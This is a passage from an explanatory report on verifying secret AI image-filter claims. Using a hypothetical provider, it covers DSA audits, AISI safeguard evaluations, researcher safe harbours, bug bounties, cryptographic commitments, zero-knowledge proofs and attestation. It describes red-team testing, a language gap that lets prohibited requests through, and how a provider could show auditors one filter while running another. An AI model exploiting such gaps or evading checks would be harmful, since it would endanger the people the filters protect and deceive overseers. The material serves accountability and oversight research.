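| Permitted edits blocked | 0.2% of 10,000 tests | The rate for each type of edit | Test pictures and their labels |
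| Child sexual abuse material | No direct tests, for legal reasons | The same | Results of lawful indirect tests |
| Thresholds and word lists | Medical and political words on the list | What each setting is meant to block | Full details, for inspection at Larkspur's offices |
| Repeated attempts | May lead to suspension | How to identify one user's attempts | Suspension after ten blocked requests |
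| Open weaknesses | One, found on 1 September; deadline 30 November | For customers with Polish users: the language affected, and advice to turn off clothing edits | Test report and repair plan |
| Appeals | How to appeal; reply within seven days | A contact for urgent cases | Number of appeals and reversals |

The public column gives an exact rate for wrongly blocked edits because that figure does not reveal a gap. The miss rates are less precise. Most languages are in the 1% to 5% band only because 500 tests are too few to support a better one. The line on child sexual abuse material looks bad, but any company in the same legal position would have to write something similar.

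Suppose Larkspur retrains its classifier in November, and it then misses 3 of 1,500 new Polish requests. The true miss rate is probably below about 0.5%, so Polish moves to the 0.1% to 1% band. Larkspur can then name Polish in the public column and describe what went wrong.

### Vague bands and leaked files

One objection to this sheet is that its bands are too vague for comparing companies. A filter that misses 1.1% of prohibited requests and one that misses 4.8% would share a band, although the second lets through more than four times as many. A company that barely qualified for a band would also have little reason to improve until it came close to the next one.

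Narrower bands would help only if companies all took the same test and ran enough tests to support the bands. A regulator with exact results from a common test could publish a ranking without the figures for each language. A customer choosing between two filters in the same band would still need the more detailed results available under contract.

Another objection is that regulators' files can leak, through hackers, careless staff or court proceedings, and more copies raise the risk. If 27 national authorities held the file and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 24% (1 − 0.99²⁷). Larkspur should therefore send the file to a single responsible authority, which could answer questions from the others without passing on copies.

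The sheet also keeps the most harmful material out of the regulator's file. Someone who stole the file would learn that Polish requests often succeeded, but would not get the requests or the classifier's parameters. A theft in October could still do serious damage, because the gap was open then. After the repair in November, most of the stolen test report would describe a weakness that Larkspur had already fixed and made public.

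## Checking claims about filters that stay secret

Larkspur's disclosure sheet gives the public only ranges for its filter's miss rates, and the evidence behind them goes to the regulator. A parent who reads "1% to 5%" can't tell whether Larkspur ran the tests, whether they resembled what people type, or whether the tested filter is the one on the website. Auditors, regulators and outside researchers can check some of this, and cryptography makes it possible to check a little more without anyone seeing the filter.

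### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor's conclusion on each legal duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The first 19 companies published their reports at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

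The auditors use techniques from financial auditing, as Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Checkbox*. They read documents, interview managers, watch procedures and repeat some steps themselves. This can show that a control exists and works on the day they check it. An approval procedure that works then will probably still work next month, but a classifier can get worse without anyone changing it, because users find new wordings that get past it.

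Companies also have a large say in what counts as passing an audit. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an audit of the social network X, makes X responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks. For several of Google's duties, a failure meant that a control worked for less than 95% of the period, the error rate was above 5%, or there was some other serious shortcoming (Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025)). If an auditor applied the 95% threshold to a filter, the company could switch it off for 18 days a year and still pass, unless the auditor treated the outage as serious in itself.

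KPMG, which itself audits platforms, compares the audit results for 23 services in *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). On Article 15, which requires yearly moderation figures, 22% of the conclusions were negative, down from 31% a year earlier. Auditors found that some services left out accuracy and error rates for automated tools, and that some published figures did not match internal data. An auditor can therefore catch a company that misreports its own test, but it is much harder to catch one that correctly reports the results of an easy test.

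The overall opinion is of little use to outsiders because one negative conclusion makes it negative. As a result, 19 of the 23 services got a negative opinion, although 79% of the individual conclusions were positive.

### What the auditors of X did not examine

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties and then hired BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, not to reach a conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. The group reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen.

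BDO therefore reached no conclusion on ten provisions, including those on assessing and reducing risks. Its audit period ended on 30 June 2025, six months before people began using Grok on a large scale to digitally undress strangers, so even a complete audit would have missed this use. The next audits cover 2025–2026, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. But the Commission is now investigating Grok, and an auditor who followed the same advice would again reach no conclusion on how X assessed its risks.

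Auditors also depend on what companies write down. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* found surprisingly little new material on generative AI in the platforms' 2025 risk reports, except Google's.

Solarova and colleagues propose adding behavioural tests, in which auditors run accounts that imitate users and record what the system does. They cite a study in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who read only the explanations would have missed this error. For Larkspur, the equivalent would be to open ordinary accounts and submit test requests in every language.

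A company chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms or paying auditors with public money as possible remedies. Rotation alone would not have helped with X, which replaced a critical auditor with a more cautious one.

### What regulators can demand and test

Regulators can check a company's claims without its voluntary cooperation. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order a very large service to provide access to its databases and explain its algorithms. Ofcom can require a company to run a test while Ofcom staff watch remotely. The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so. A regulator can therefore choose its own test requests and run them on the live product, which is about the strongest check available.

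These checks are limited by how often regulators carry them out. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the Act and opened 15 investigations by January 2026. Only three of the investigations had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. A Commission official has since named generative AI as a key enforcement issue for 2026 (Brandstätter, 2026, *GenAI, design features are key for 2026 DSA enforcement, commission official says*).

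The Digital Services Act requires a separate risk assessment before a company adds a feature likely to have a critical impact on its risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* lists this duty among the matters under investigation. If X never sent this assessment, officials had nothing to check before the harm began.

The public also has to trust the regulator. In September 2023, a journalist asked the Commission for X's first risk report. The Commission refused, citing X's commercial interests and later its own investigation. X published a redacted version 14 months after the request. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) found maladministration because the Commission had presumed the whole report was confidential instead of examining it. A regulator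 checking a filter could publish one sentence stating that it had repeated the company's test and confirmed the band, which wouldn't help anyone evade the filter.

### The British institute's method

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out five steps for judging whether safeguards are good enough. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans further checks after release, and justifies its conclusion. Larkspur would have to write down its target for Polish before testing, so it could not decide afterwards that 12% was acceptable.

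AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces a later example of a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Testers first estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then estimates how many people would give up before succeeding. Suppose 1,000 people a year want a prohibited result, getting it takes 40 hours, and 2% of them would persist that long. About 20 people a year would then succeed. Testers can measure the 40 hours fairly well, but the 2% is mostly a guess. If the true figure is 10%, 100 people would succeed.

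AISI's own tests have concentrated on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, so they provide little evidence about illegal pictures. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that the institute would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, publish only selected results, and not certify any system as safe. As with MLCommons' hidden prompts, outsiders have to trust that the tests are good. Results also go out of date, and AISI lists new ways around safeguards among the outside developments that can change how a system behaves after a test.

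### Independent researchers

Researchers independent of the company and the state can test the public product. They need only an account and a set of requests, and they can publish embarrassing results. But companies' terms of service usually forbid trying to get past the safeguards.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. An artist who showed that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images repeatedly lost access without warning or explanation. Researchers also fear lawsuits under American laws against unauthorised access to computers and against breaking technical protections on copyrighted works.

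Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them. The technical safe harbour is a promise to try not to penalise their accounts, and to restore any the company wrongly suspends. In return, researchers would respect privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, and universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants.

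Offenders could pose as researchers to claim this protection, as they could with the protection for testers that Pfefferkorn wants from Congress. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what a person did, which the company or a court can examine afterwards. Someone who shared a phrase that gets past the filter on a forum would lose the protection. This is a good answer for text and for pictures of consenting adults, but not for child sexual abuse material. A company cannot waive criminal law, so testers need the kind of legal permission that Britain has begun to create.

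OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope somewhat unclear. In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and another group of co-authors proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of more than security bugs, and a shared centre to send each report to every affected company.

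Outside tests also have a technical limit, because researchers often can't tell whether a filter caught a failed request, the model refused it, or the app cut off the answer. The tests therefore measure the miss rate of the whole product on the day of the test. A parent may want that figure, but it can't confirm a claim about one classifier.

### Paying people to find flaws

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find a flaw and report it privately. The company sets the target, the rules and the reward. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method that would defeat GPT-5's biology safeguards on ten questions, and required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement.

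If nobody claims a bounty for breaking a filter, the filter may be strong, or the prize may be too small for skilled people to bother. The number of hours testers spent helps show which is true, so a company should publish it with the result. It should also say which version the testers attacked. Anthropic's first large bounty for its weapons classifiers, for instance, tested only the prototype, not the practical version. When testers sign a confidentiality agreement, the public hears about failures only if the company announces them.

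### Committing to a secret

A cryptographic commitment lets a provider keep something secret and later prove that it hasn't changed. Larkspur can publish an exact hash of its classifier file, from which nobody can recover the classifier. If Larkspur later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor computes the file's hash and checks that it matches the published one.

A hash alone doesn't hide a short secret. If Larkspur committed to the words "Polish: 12%", anyone could hash the same phrase with every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which hash matched. Larkspur would therefore add a long random number before hashing and reveal that number only when it opened the commitment.

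A commitment takes almost no effort to make and works for files of any size. It proves that Larkspur had this file on this date and has not swapped it since, but not that the file is a good filter or that the website uses it.

### Apple's list from two countries

In August 2021, Apple announced a much more elaborate design, for finding known child sexual abuse images among photos that people upload to its iCloud storage. The list of hashes had to stay secret, but users feared that a government might slip in other pictures, such as political posters. Apple (2021) proposed these protections:

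- A hash would go on the list only if at least two child-safety organisations, under different governments, had each supplied it.
- Apple would ship the same encrypted list to every phone in the world and publish a fingerprint of it, which users could compare with the one on their own phone.
- An outside auditor could confirm at Apple's offices that the list contained only the overlap, without the organisations handing over their pictures or raw hashes.

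The matching used private set intersection. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that this lets two parties find the items their lists share without disclosing anything else about the lists. Apple added a threshold so that its servers could read nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Staff would then look at low-resolution copies before reporting anyone.

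Apple set the threshold at 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. It found 3 false matches in a test on 100 million innocent photos, but assumed a much higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with a million photos would expect one false match, and reaching 30 by chance would be practically impossible. This holds only if the errors are independent. Thirty nearly identical photos of the same scene might all match, and so might pictures deliberately altered to cause a match. The staff review was meant to catch such cases.

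Few experts disputed the mathematics of Apple's system, according to Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk (2026) in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*. Most of the argument was about the people and organisations around the matching, which the proofs did not cover. Critics objected that the system placed too much trust in Apple's operators and gave users no way to detect abuse. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. Canetti and colleagues also found a leak that had apparently gone unnoticed for years: the way Apple stored the scanned images could identify users with fewer matches than the threshold.

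### Public checks on a hidden list

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed checks that do not rely on an auditor's visit. The service can prove to anyone that named outside groups approved the secret list, and can prove that a particular lawful file is not on it. It also eventually notifies users whose files it matched by mistake. The researchers describe the protocols as practical and efficient, but say that technology alone cannot fully settle whether to trust the list or the software.

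The approval proof shows that the groups signed, but they may have done so without looking carefully. The second check covers one file at a time, so a campaign group could confirm that its poster is absent but would learn nothing about other people's posters.

A provider of generative AI could adapt both ideas for a list of blocked words. Two organisations in different countries might approve every coded term on Larkspur's list, and a journalist could ask for proof that "abortion" is not on it. But there are far fewer words than possible pictures, so if Larkspur answered every such question, somebody could work through a dictionary and reconstruct the list from the words Larkspur could not prove were absent. Larkspur would have to limit the questions to, say, medical and political terms.

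None of this applies to classifiers, which have no list of entries to approve. When a classifier screens newly generated pictures, the claim to check is its score on a test.

### Proving a test score

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing its private inputs. Larkspur would have to commit to its classifier before seeing the test requests, or it could train a special classifier to pass them. A tester would then supply 1,500 labelled requests, and Larkspur would run the classifier on them and produce a proof that the committed classifier blocked 1,497. Anyone could check the proof with a short computation.

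The main drawback is the computing power required. zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 1,500 requests would take about 16 days on one machine. A company could manage this once a year, and a small classifier would take much less time. Proving every live request would be impractical for a busy service.

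The proof guarantees only that the score was calculated correctly. Larkspur's score would still be nearly meaningless if the tester had written 1,500 easy requests.

### Whether the tested filter is the one running

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during the test. A provider could similarly use a strict filter for auditors and a lenient one for customers. It might also, with no intent to deceive, test one version and release an update the next day.

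Some processors can produce evidence about what they are running. The chip computes a hash of the loaded program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A customer's software can compare that hash with the one in the audit report before it sends a request. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip, the slowdown was below 7% for most typical language-model requests.

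The customer has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from some of these processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a provider that runs its own servers has. The signed hash also has to cover the whole chain of software, because if it covers only the classifier, Larkspur could run the approved file and ignore its output.

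*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes a device on the network connection that hashes everything entering and leaving a group of AI computers. Inspectors later pick some of the hashes, rerun the same inputs in a separate facility, and check whether the outputs match. Hashing each small packet of data requires storing an enormous number of hashes, but inspectors can check each one by repeating very little computation. A single hash for a whole month would take almost no storage, but checking it would require repeating the entire month's computation.

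Inspectors can reduce the work by checking a random sample of answers. If the provider used a different program for 1 answer in 1,000, inspectors who reran 3,000 randomly chosen requests would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those answers. But the provider has to keep the original requests and answers for this check, which is a serious privacy problem for a website full of people's photographs.

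### Checking Larkspur's repair

Suppose a university laboratory wants to confirm that Larkspur's Polish filter, which used to miss 12% of requests, now misses about 0.2%. Larkspur publishes a commitment to the new filter, including its thresholds. The laboratory then writes 1,500 Polish requests, using photographs of consenting adults, and runs them while an auditor watches. The auditor checks the filter against the commitment and confirms the score.

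A month later, the laboratory sends 30 more requests through ordinary accounts. If the website still used the old filter, there would be a 98% chance that at least one would get through (1 − 0.88³⁰). With the new filter, the chance is only about 6%, so 30 requests are enough to expose a complete swap. If Larkspur used the old filter for only one Polish request in ten, the chance that at least one would get through would be about 34%, and the laboratory would need a much larger sample.

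Larkspur suspends accounts after ten blocked requests, so the laboratory will keep losing its accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a provider could either exempt a tester's accounts in advance or restore them afterwards, when the tester shows who it is. Restoring them is better for this test, because with an exemption Larkspur would know which requests were tests and could treat them differently.

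The choice of requests is the hardest part to verify. The laboratory's staff can invent wordings, but they may miss those that people who make fake nudes share in private groups. Larkspur's records would help, although its blocked requests show mainly what the filter already catches. Reports from victims and users are a better source of requests that the filter missed, and the laboratory could ask for a sample of them under a confidentiality agreement. Even then, it would be testing the filter against past methods, and people may have since found new ones.
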